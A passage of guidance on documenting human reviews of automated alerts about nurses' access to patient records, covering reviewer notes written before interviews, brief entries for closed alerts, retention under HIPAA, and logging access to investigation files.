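The reviewer's reasons are the easiest item to fill in without a meaningful review, even unintentionally. "Reviewed, appears suspicious" could describe any alert and does little to show that the human involvement was meaningful. A more useful note shows what the reviewer checked, such as "Rota has the nurse in surgery all night; no order or referral; ward manager knows of no cover arrangement". The reviewer should write this before the interview, so that nobody can rewrite the grounds for suspicion to fit what the nurse said.

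Closed alerts need a shorter entry with the score, the feature values and the reason for closing. Without these details, the hospital can't answer a nurse who asks why a colleague's similar access led to no action.

The file will contain sensitive information about the nurse and the patient, so the hospital should limit who can open it and set a date for deleting it. HIPAA requires American hospitals to keep their documentation of sanctions for six years. If the reviewer closed an alert in ten minutes, the hospital should keep the nurse's name on it for much less than six years, and can delete the name once there is no realistic prospect of a complaint. The hospital should also log every access to the file, because people are tempted to look up investigations into their colleagues.
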